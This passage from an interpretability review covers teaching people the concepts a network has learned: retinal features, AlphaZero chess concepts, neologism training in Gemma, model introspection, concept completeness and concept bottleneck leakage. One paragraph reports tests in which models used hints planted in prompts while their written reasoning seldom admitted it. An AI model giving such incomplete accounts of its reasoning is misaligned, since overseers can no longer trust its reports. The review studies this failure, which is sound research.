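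The researchers tested the guesses on two more sets of photographs from the hospital, which the network had never used. In the first set, of 100 photographs, nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant. Brighter discs and sharper disc edges, which had been striking in the altered pictures, were not among them. In the second set, of 400 photographs, five of the nine remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The effect size is the difference between the averages for men and women, divided by the typical spread within each sex.

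| Feature of men's eyes | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker area around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |

All five effects shrank in the larger set, most by two thirds or more. Effects usually shrink when researchers pick the largest differences from a small sample, because some of those differences are partly due to chance. Disc size, which had looked like one of the better clues, failed in the larger set, where its effect fell from 0.71 to 0.12. Researchers who stopped after the first 100 photographs would have taught doctors several exaggerated or false claims.

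Two of the five survivors are less secure than the others. The printed probabilities match tests that count only differences in the predicted direction, which is defensible at this stage because the researchers had stated the direction beforehand. If the tests had allowed for a difference in either direction, the total length of the vessels and their coverage near the temple would have missed the usual 5% threshold. The count of nine is also slightly puzzling, because the article's results for the first 100 photographs show ten differences below that threshold. The tenth, vessel coverage in the macula, never reached the second test. Other groups' maps suggest that the macula matters, so it would have been a good candidate to keep.

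### What fifteen minutes of training achieved

The 26 ophthalmologists and the 31 untrained volunteers took two tests, each with 100 pairs and no feedback. Between the tests, they saw a short illustrated presentation on the features and practised on 50 pairs with feedback. Both groups went from about 52% correct on the first test to about 66% on the second.

The evidence for this improvement is much stronger than for the grandmasters', because more people took part and each judged 100 pairs. There was again no untrained control group, so some of the gain could come from having taken the test before. But people who get no feedback have little chance to learn which eye is the man's, so practice alone is unlikely to have added 14 points.

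Scores had been higher during practice, at 74% for the ophthalmologists and 80% for the volunteers. Some of what people learned may have faded as soon as the feedback stopped, or the practice pairs may have been easier. The researchers also tested everyone's memory for unfamiliar objects, to see whether some people are better at recognizing things by sight. Those who did well on this test tended to do better in the practice, although among the ophthalmologists this link depended heavily on one person. Memory test scores didn't predict who improved most on the retinal test afterwards.

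Delavari and colleagues suggest that people ended up about as good as the network. The scores are close, which would be consistent with people having learned everything the researchers got out of the network, but equal scores can come from different features. A rough calculation gives a reason for doubt. If the measurements are normally distributed, a feature with an effect size between 0.19 and 0.30 lets someone shown one man's eye and one woman's eye tell which is which 55% to 58% of the time. Using all five features perfectly would give about 65% if they were independent. They are not, since an eye with more branches nearly always has more branching points, so the real ceiling should be lower.

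People scored 66%, slightly more than the five features should allow. They may have judged the features more accurately than the measuring software did, or learned something from the 50 practice pairs that no one had pointed out. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because everyone had both the presentation and the practice. Two more groups, one with only the presentation and one with only the practice, would show how much of the skill came from the presentation.

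The larger gap is between 66% and the 97% that Poplin and colleagues' network achieved. Delavari and colleagues' network was much weaker, and people could hardly learn from it what it had not learned itself. Applying the same procedure to a stronger network might yield more features, but they might be dozens of tiny ones that no doctor could keep in mind. People have not yet been taught most of what the best networks use to tell the sexes apart.

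### Learning to judge without learning why

People can be trained on a visual task without being given any reasons. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, taught people with no medical background to detect certain breast cancers in mammograms. Hegdé uses "deep learning" to mean that people learn as neural networks do, from many labelled examples, so the title is a little misleading because no network taught the participants.

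The 14 people in the main experiment looked at one mammogram at a time, for as long as they liked, and pressed a button to say whether it showed cancer. They heard a sound if they were right and nothing if they were wrong. Nobody told them what cancer looks like or where to look. The mammograms without cancer were difficult because they came from women whom doctors had called back for further tests before deciding that the abnormality was benign.

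Participants trained in blocks of 48 mammograms until they reached a set standard in three consecutive blocks on one day. The standard was equivalent to recognising about 75% of the cancers while wrongly reporting cancer in about 25% of the other mammograms. They then took a test without feedback, on mammograms not used in training. Hegdé found that they had learned to detect the cancers at a statistically significant level, and that their eye movements had changed as they learned.

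Four people withdrew from the wider study, which included three smaller experiments, and Hegdé excluded them. If they left because they were making no progress, the results overstate how well the method works. The cancers were also of two kinds that are comparatively easy to see, masses and microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium). Hegdé says that the participants had not learned all that a radiologist needs. Even so, feedback was enough to teach them a real skill. Hegdé also cites earlier work in which pigeons, which cannot explain their judgments, learned to detect signs of cancer in medical images by comparable methods.

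Hegdé's main experiment does not establish that the participants had no reasons for their answers, because they only had to say whether there was a cancer. Some of them may have worked out for themselves that clusters of white specks were a bad sign, and could have said so if asked. In a small follow-up experiment, four participants rated how different the two mammograms in each pair looked, and the results suggested that they had learned similar information. That makes it a little more likely that they could have given a shared description, but the ratings don't describe what they learned.

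Participants in Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug-shot research also learned from feedback, and when the researchers asked them what differed between the faces, many gave similar answers. This is some evidence that people can describe what they learn this way, but people already have plenty of words for faces. The grandmasters, who have plenty of words for chess, could explain each of AlphaZero's moves after seeing the continuation, but a good explanation of one move is not a rule for recognising other positions where the idea applies.

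A simple way to test whether people can explain a skill they have learned is to have them teach it to someone else. After training on examples alone, each person writes instructions for the task, and a second group tries it using only those instructions. If the second group improves, the first group could explain at least part of what it knew. If the second group stays at chance while the first performs well, the first group had learned a real skill but had not managed to put it into words. Chick sexing would have passed this test once a researcher had written down the right feature, so a skill can seem impossible to explain for years merely because nobody has found the explanation.

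The distinction matters a great deal to a patient. Suppose a radiologist trained by feedback agrees with a model that a mammogram looks suspicious, but can't say why. The patient now has a second opinion, which is useful if the radiologist's record is good, but she still has no reason she could examine or dispute. Delavari and colleagues' volunteers could at least point to a dark ring around the disc and say that it suggested a man. The reason was weak, but someone with no training could check the photograph for the ring.

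## Models asked to describe their own concepts

A retinal network produces a score and AlphaZero produces moves, so researchers had to work out the systems' concepts from pictures, internal numbers and example games. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text, so people can ask it what it counts as a good answer, and in principle it could teach them its concepts. But its reply will be fluent whether or not it is true, so someone has to check it.

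### The case for coining words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words to talk with a model about its concepts. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to agree. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single number inside a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A familiar name encourages people to assume that the machine's concept matches their own, while a new name would remind them that it probably differs in ways nobody has investigated.

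A useful word also has to be neither too broad nor too narrow. "Thing" covers so much that a listener learns almost nothing from it, while people would rarely need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table. Hewitt and colleagues think a complete account of a network's arithmetic is too narrow and a test of its outputs alone is too broad. Words also combine, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", so people could use a new word in requests that nobody had planned for.

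Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing language may be able to describe any concept at greater length, but they compare doing so to having to describe a house every time you want to mention one. Their argument for new words is therefore about convenience, and it works best for researchers who discuss the same concept every day. A patient who needs to understand one judgment would get more from the long description than from the new word. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

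Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models grow, since larger models have already learned much of what people know. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will probably widen it. AlphaZero is some evidence for both sides, because it rediscovered many human chess concepts and also played moves that grandmasters had to study.

### Training a single word

Later in 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea in detail, mostly on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word, initially gave it the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate", and froze everything else in the model. They then trained the new embedding on examples that paired a question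 and a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ is the new word, with an answer that showed the concept.

In its simplest form, the training looks for the embedding e that will

minimise the average of −log p(answer | question and request; e)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the example answer. The quantity falls as that answer becomes more likely. The researchers got better results from a version that also compares the example with the model's ordinary answer and favours the example. Because they changed nothing else, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

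Next, they asked the model what the word meant, either by requesting synonyms or by asking it twelve open questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers to the twelve questions into one description. To check a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the behaviour came back, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

### "Give me a lack answer"

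*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post, describes an early, informal experiment in which the researchers trained the new word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One of them was "lack". The researchers first took this as a failure, since they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise". But when they asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma replied, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

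Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences without any such request and 15.8 with "lack". The example answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%, of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the examples. It also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The blog post adds that asking Gemma for a "single-sentence" answer does not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" described the style better than the researchers' own label, at least as an instruction to a model.

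Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The name depends on their own judgment that "lack" has little to do with brevity. Some people asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing from it, and asking a hundred people would be an easy way to check. The transfer to Gemini is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Google built both models, which may have learned the association from similar material.

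The main experiment used seven concepts. The table shows how far the new word, the long description and the best single synonym each closed the gap between ordinary answers and the examples. Figures above 100% mean the answers went further than the examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
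| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions worked nearly as well as the trained word on average, which is impressive because nobody had given Gemma a description of any concept during training. Single synonyms did much worse, and many seem to come from the starting word. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Some strange synonyms may therefore come from the starting word and have little to do with the concept.

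The long descriptions have a different weakness. Gemini worked from Gemma's questionnaire answers, which could display the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", where Gemini may have relied only on how often Gemma used the word. The same could be true of the concept for short answers. If Gemma describes it in very few words, a careful reader can identify the concept from the description's length alone.

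A description can also pass the plug-in test without being right. The description for wrong answers called for a random word or string of characters, no complete sentences, and perhaps a refusal. The resulting answers were wrong, more so than the examples had been. But a person who read the description would expect gibberish and might not recognise a clear, confident answer containing a false fact as an instance of the concept. Plug-in evaluation measures whether a description controls a model, whereas a lay-intelligible explanation has to let a person predict or dispute what the model does. "Lack" can therefore pass plug-in evaluation without being a lay-intelligible explanation.

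### Letting the model teach

Kim and colleagues propose that models teach people in conversation, an approach they call "agentic interpretability". They imagine a language-model version of AlphaZero that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It would then introduce a new chess concept in small steps, set puzzles to locate misunderstandings and answer the player's questions. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero trial received only positions and solutions.

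Under the proposed measure, the person predicts the model's verdicts on new inputs after the lesson, such as whether it rates an answer as good. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's verdicts. If the researchers cannot obtain those verdicts directly, they would measure a practical result instead, such as whether the chess player's rating rises.

This is close to what a person affected by a judgment needs, but the raw score can be misleading. If a model approves 70% of answers, someone who always predicts approval will be right 70% of the time without learning anything. An experiment should also include people who see the same examples without a conversation, because Hegdé's volunteers learned to detect cancers from feedback alone.

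Kim and colleagues gave hypothetical examples but ran no trial. Because human tests are slow and expensive, they suggested using language models as stand-ins for students during development. The "lack" result is a reason for caution, because a simulated student might follow an explanation that means nothing to a person, and the researchers would count the lesson as a success.

They also concede that models do not know why they behave as they do. They compare this to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules of their grammar. They hope that a person could help uncover the pattern by asking questions, such as how the model would respond to a series of slightly different cases. The model's answers would serve as data, which could be useful even if its own theory about them were wrong.

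### What a model is in a position to say

The difficulty may come partly from how models store information. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched several versions of Anthropic's Claude for the internal patterns that the model can put into words.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the internal numbers at one layer would alter the model's output, both immediately and later in the text. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

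J = average of ∂(final internal numbers) / ∂(internal numbers at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's numbers by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Suppose a model has two internal numbers, 4 and 1. If their average effects on "spider" are 0.5 and −0.2, "spider" scores 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.8. If their average effects on "ant" are 0.1 and 0.6, "ant" scores 1.0. The lens would list "spider" first, even if the model is not about to output either word.

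Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the model's internal numbers. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the patterns that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually 25 or fewer. When they told the model to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" appeared in the lens before the answer. After they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model named rugby. They could also change unspoken steps of reasoning this way. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but answered 6 when they replaced "spider" with "ant". Across 50 questions of this type, the swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

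They then split the model's full pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore has little direct effect on what it says about it.

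Information that the model does not report can still guide its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, although no character count appeared in the lens. The count did appear when the researchers asked for it. Information that the model uses without reporting can thus become available when somebody asks for it, at least if it has a simple name.

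Anthropic says that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does. Suppressing it badly damaged performance on translation and multi-step questions, but barely affected simple classification, such as judging whether a text is positive. Many of the judgments people want explained are classifications. If a language model made such a judgment outside its J-space, its later explanation could draw on something other than what produced the judgment.

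The lens can list only items in the model's vocabulary, so a concept without a one-word name may appear as loosely related words or not at all. At some points, the researchers could not make sense of the words at the top of the list. They do not know whether these were noise, concepts without a one-word name or real content that they failed to recognise, and a concept that humans lack could look like any of the three.

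### How accurate the accounts are

Models' explanations of their answers often leave out something that influenced those answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this in only a minority of cases. "I used the hint" is easy to understand, so a shortage of words does not explain the omissions.

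A model may still have some access to itself that an observer lacks. In one experiment the survey covers, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgments about language in which the advantage of self-report came mostly from similarity between models. A model can predict another that closely resembles it without access to the other's internal states. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites the further concern that a report can be accurate without depending on the internal state it describes.

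Researchers can test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states by changing its internal numbers and leaving the visible text alone. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) did this at different positions in a text and identified components that influence whether the model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. This is good evidence that some reports depend on internal states. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal numbers from a change to their input. They may only be detecting that something is unusual, which requires much less than describing a concept.

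Ratings have similar problems. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that when researchers altered a model's internal state, its numerical rating of that state changed as expected, but the rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for a different concept. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers induced what they call a pain state, which changed a model's behaviour and could still be read from its internal numbers. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without that training it reported the state no more often than in matched comparisons, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model's failure to mention a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept did not affect its answer.

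### Concepts without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments used concepts that people already have, such as flattery, brevity, soccer and Spanish. Researchers chose them because they had to know the right answer to grade the model's description.

Two experiments with new words came closer to a machine's own concept. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma grade several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word for "good" on the difference between its highest-graded and lowest-graded answers. Requests for extremely "good" answers produced effusive writing, which Gemma graded 3.8 out of 5 on average. When the request was for extremely "not good" answers, the average was 3.2, and Gemma could refuse to answer, which it tended to grade low. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from these results, although Kim and colleagues point out that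 a model's idea of quality is partly human, because people trained and prompted it.

In the other experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. People have no everyday concept of this property. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. This shows that one model can learn through a word which answers another model rates as more probable, but leaves open whether anyone could explain the pattern in those answers to a person.

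Neither plug-in evaluation nor Kim and colleagues' prediction test needs a correct description for comparison. Researchers could therefore train a word on positions that share one of AlphaZero's chess concepts, ask a language model to describe the word, and then replace the word with that description to see whether the model makes the same choices. They could then test whether the description helps players predict those choices. If the model made the same choices but the description did not help the players, the result would be another "lack".

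## Measuring how much of a judgment named concepts account for

A description of one concept can be accurate and still account for very little of a model's judgment. Someone who has a whole list of concepts needs to know how much of the model's performance the list recovers. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this, which they call completeness:

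completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (the model's accuracy − chance)

The score subtracts chance accuracy because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right without any concepts. A score of 0 means the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they do as well as the model.

Yeh and colleagues measure the accuracy using only the concepts by splitting the network at one layer. They score how strongly each concept vector is present in the internal numbers at that layer and discard everything else. The second half of the network takes a full list of internal numbers as input, so they train a small extra network to rebuild one from the concept scores. The second half then computes the output from the rebuilt list. The formula uses the best accuracy any such rebuilding could achieve, which they approximate by training.

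Yeh and colleagues measured completeness on a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Four concept vectors had a completeness of 0.97, so the concepts alone must have given an accuracy of about 89% (0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4). Software found the vectors, and the researchers then read the phrases closest to each one. Two vectors were plainly negative, and a third collected praise such as "excellent" and "wonderful". The fourth seemed to be about the plot, without praising or criticising the film. Yet adding phrases of this kind to reviews raised the network's average score from 0.516 to 0.594, and the label "talk about the plot" doesn't explain why. A list of concepts can therefore be nearly complete even if some of them have no satisfactory name. The researchers similarly say that if completeness is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may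 be relying on something hard to explain.

Completeness also differs from the share of relevant concepts that someone has found. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of ten independent switches are up. Someone who knows the positions of nine switches can only guess whether the light is on, so those nine score 0, and adding the tenth raises the score to 1.

### An illustration from the retina

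The same formula works with AUCs in place of accuracies. The measurements that Yamashita's group combined by hand gave 77.9% for sex, which Dieck and colleagues also report as an AUC, and Poplin and colleagues' network reached 0.97. The completeness of the named measurements would then be

(0.779 − 0.5) / (0.97 − 0.5) = 0.279 / 0.47, or about 59%.

With the group's later figure of 0.804, it would be 65%. Yamashita and colleagues compare that figure with the network's 97% as if both were percentages of photographs classified correctly. They conclude that the known parameters are "insufficient", and this conclusion also holds for AUCs.

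The 59% is only an illustration, because the two studies tested very different people, and Yamashita's formula might do better or worse on Poplin and colleagues' patients. The figure also depends on whether performance is measured by AUC or accuracy. If the scores for men and women are normally distributed with equal spread, the two AUCs correspond to accuracies of about 71% and 91%, and completeness drops to about 51%.

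The result also depends on which model people are compared with. After training, people in Delavari and colleagues' experiment correctly picked the man's eye in 66% of pairs. Their advantage over chance was about 70% as large as that of the study's own network, but only 34% as large as that of Poplin and colleagues' network. A better model therefore lowers the measured completeness of an existing list of concepts, even when people know no less than before.

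Even a score of 1 would not prove that the list contains the features the model uses. The formula compares each set of answers only with the truth, so two predictors that are each right 90% of the time can disagree in up to 20% of cases. Strong networks can also strongly prefer different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In one well-known opening position, where many players consider two replies equally good, two of the networks gave about 90% of their probability to one reply, and the other two gave more than 85% to the other.

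It is safer to compare the concepts with the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines incompleteness as the smallest average gap between the model's outputs and anything that can be calculated from the concepts. Ludwig and Mullainathan also compared named features with the network's predictions, and found that the features explained 27.3% of the variation in those predictions.

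### Models that have to decide through named concepts

Engineers can also try to design a model so that named concepts fully account for its judgments. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores the input for each concept on a fixed list, such as "curved beak", and a second part chooses the answer from those scores alone. A person can inspect the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

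The usual test dataset contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and researchers normally use 112 concepts with it. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ordinary classifiers that received only the concept labels people had assigned to each photograph. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time. The reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is above 70%, although in theory they predict the species from the concepts alone.

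Some of the difference may be legitimate. A single online worker labelled each photograph, so the labels contain errors, and a network may detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label omits. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a rough reference, not a ceiling. But part of the difference comes from leakage, where a concept's score carries information its name does not cover. For example, if a model always scores "curved beak" at 0.91 for one species and 0.87 for another, both scores mean yes, but the exact score also identifies the species.

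*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. One possible remedy is to round every score to yes or no, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. For a bottleneck model trained on each photograph's own labels, Saralajew and colleagues found that species could be recovered from the scores with 57.2% accuracy before rounding and 52.1% after. That is still well above 37.5%, so most of the extra information remained after rounding.

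The labels that researchers usually train on make the problem worse. They come from a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species gets the same labels, including a leg colour even when the legs are hidden. These labels match what people recorded for the individual photograph only about 82% of the time, yet the bottleneck model reproduced them with 95% accuracy. To do this, the model must partly recognise the species and fill in its typical features, when it is supposed to identify the species from those features.

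Saralajew and colleagues tested how much depends on seeing the whole bird by basing each concept's score on a small patch of the photograph. They used the BagNet design, which others had applied to retinal images, and kept the majority-vote labels.

| What each concept score can draw on | Concept labels predicted correctly | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
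| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carry about as much information about the species as people's labels do. But even these scores often depend on the wrong part of the bird. The patch that most affected a score was close to the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the head is a good clue to the species and the species determines every label.

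A person disputing such a judgment may correctly point out that the wing is not striped, but correcting the "striped wing" score may have an effect unrelated to wings, because the second part of the model has learned to use that score as evidence of a species. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that corrections can even make a leaky model less accurate.

### Leaving room for what has no name

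Some designs give up the strict bottleneck to regain accuracy. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers and a single score. People see the score, but the model bases its predictions on the lists. In tests by Saralajew and colleagues, it identified species with 76.9% accuracy using majority-vote labels and 67.5% using labels for each photograph. The ordinary bottleneck reached 72.6% and 58.2%, which suggests that the stricter design lowers accuracy by about 4 to 9 percentage points.

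However, the visible scores do not fully account for the embedding model's decisions. A probe that used only those scores fell short of the model's accuracy by 7 points with the majority-vote labels and by 15 with the other labels. A probe that used the hidden lists nearly matched the model's accuracy. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the model's choice of species in 19.4% of cases.

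An unnamed channel can still be the right choice. Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, and they agree that not every gain in accuracy is a defect. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) deliberately removes concepts from its test data. With a machine-only concept, the gap is unavoidable because nobody can put the concept on the list. If the model has a separate channel for whatever the list misses, engineers can switch that channel off and measure how much accuracy is lost. Otherwise the information can leak into a named concept such as "curved beak", and people will mistake it for information about beaks.

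A low leakage score doesn't show that named concepts account for a judgment either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.0523 and another design scored 0.0017. The second design's concepts leak little because it predicts the answer directly from the image, so they contribute little to the answer.

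### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's design did not require it to decide through human concepts, so McGrath and colleagues had to test afterwards which ones they could read from it. They used 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as forks and pins, along with the components of the hand-written evaluation function in Stockfish 8, an older chess program. They fitted probes at every layer and at many points in training, using up to 100,000 positions from recorded games.

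The probes did surprisingly well on some complex concepts. They predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers onward. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly.

The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from a weighted sum of human concepts. Material, meaning the value of the pieces on the board, mattered early in training, while king safety and piece mobility mattered only from about 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the weights for individual pieces were close to the values in chess textbooks. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, described a similar order after looking at games between successive versions, before he had seen the other results. The order therefore probably reflects how the program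 played, not just how the probes worked.

Much remained unexplained. Most probes stopped improving about halfway through the network, which suggests that the listed concepts mainly describe its earlier layers. The researchers used software to split the later layers' internal numbers into recurring patterns, but could not explain most of those patterns. Some human concepts, including several about pawns, were hard to find anywhere in the network. Schut and colleagues later searched for the concepts that such a list leaves out.

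McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead, while Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search. Any chess player could follow this explanation, and the researchers' list of concepts already included being able to capture the queen.

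### Why a readable concept may be unused

A probe can read some concepts that a network hardly seems to use. In AlphaZero, one such concept is Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns the mix of pieces each side has. McGrath and colleagues could read it from AlphaZero's early layers, but it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation, and by the last of the 20 layers the probe could no longer find it. Counting every readable concept as part of the explanation would wrongly include imbalance.

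The network might also compute something different that matches the human concept in nearly every position. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two match there as well.

To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to change that concept and see how the network's output changes. This is hard in chess because concepts depend on each other. Suppose White can capture Black's queen, which is shielding Black's king from attack. If researchers move the queen to safety, they also put the king in check, so two concepts change at once. They can alter the network's internal numbers instead of the board, but this may produce a state that never occurs in normal play, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how it normally evaluates positions.

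A probe can also miss a concept that the network uses. McGrath and colleagues limited how many internal numbers each probe relied on. If the network marks a capturable queen separately for each square, such a probe may learn only the squares where captures are common. Its score would then be too low, even though the network contains all the information.

### Splitting a network into thousands of features

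Probes need a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list by splitting a layer's internal numbers into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard version:

h = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bh + b

Here x is the original list of internal numbers, h is the longer list of features, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables of weights A and B and the constants a and b to minimise

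‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features. Suppose x is (3, 1), the reconstruction is (2.8, 1.1), and the two active features have values 2 and 1. The first term is then 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With λ at 0.01, the second is 0.01 × (2 + 1) = 0.03.

Kůr and colleagues prove that the features can reproduce the model's output with an error of at most L times the reconstruction error, where L is the most that the rest of the network can amplify a small change. If L is 5 and the average reconstruction error is 0.02, the average error in the output is at most 0.1. The guarantee is weak when L is large, because even a small reconstruction error then allows a large error in the output.

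The guarantee does not ensure that people can understand the features. A network's internal numbers are themselves a complete list with no reconstruction error, but nobody would accept them as an explanation. Forcing most features to be inactive is supposed to make the rest easier to name, but *CE-Bench* (2025) notes a known trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) found that, in two common designs, allowing 128 active features instead of 32 tended to make them less interpretable, though its own design largely avoided the loss. In the common designs, then, features that are easier to describe tend to leave more unexplained.

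### Scoring the descriptions

An autoencoder can have too many features for people to examine, so researchers usually use language models to describe them. The share of features with a reliable description depends on how the researchers score the descriptions and what score they count as reliable.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an older method. GPT-4 reads five passages that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each word of ten other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

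More recent methods ask only whether the feature is active in a passage. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests 1,000 descriptions per group of autoencoders in this way. For each feature, a language model sees four passages where the feature is active and four where it is not. If p is the share of active passages that fit the description, and q is the share of inactive passages that the model correctly rejects, the score is

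2pq / (p + q)

A description that fits all four active passages and rules out two of the four inactive ones scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. "Any English text" fits all four active passages but rules out none of the inactive ones, so it scores 0, even though it classifies half of the passages correctly.

The inactive passages are therefore essential. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes a version of the test in which the judge sees a new passage that also activates the feature and decides whether it fits with the others. The paper takes a high score to mean that the feature represents "a single, coherent concept". But a judge who finds a loose theme in everything would also give high scores.

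*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether newly written passages that should activate a feature do so. It found eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 but which none of the new passages activated. The way the passages began may explain three of these, but the others suggest that a description can fit the examples and still be much broader than the feature. It also found features with low description scores that responded reliably to new passages and that the researchers found understandable. So a count of features with high-scoring descriptions includes some that are poorly described and leaves out some that people can understand.

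Results can omit features that have no label. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) measures what share of a model's active features relate to a habit trained into it, and it excludes all unlabelled features. If 150 features are active, 100 have labels and 40 of those are relevant, the share is 40% without the unlabelled features and at least 27% with them. Excluding them may suit that study's purpose, but an estimate of completeness has to include them because a machine-only concept is most likely to be among them.

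A more direct measure would combine the two approaches. Researchers could switch off every feature without a reliable description, run the rest of the network, and put the resulting accuracy into Yeh and colleagues' formula. They would still need to test the descriptions on people, because a language model normally judges them, and "lack" worked as an instruction to a language model without telling a person much.

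### What a low score can mean

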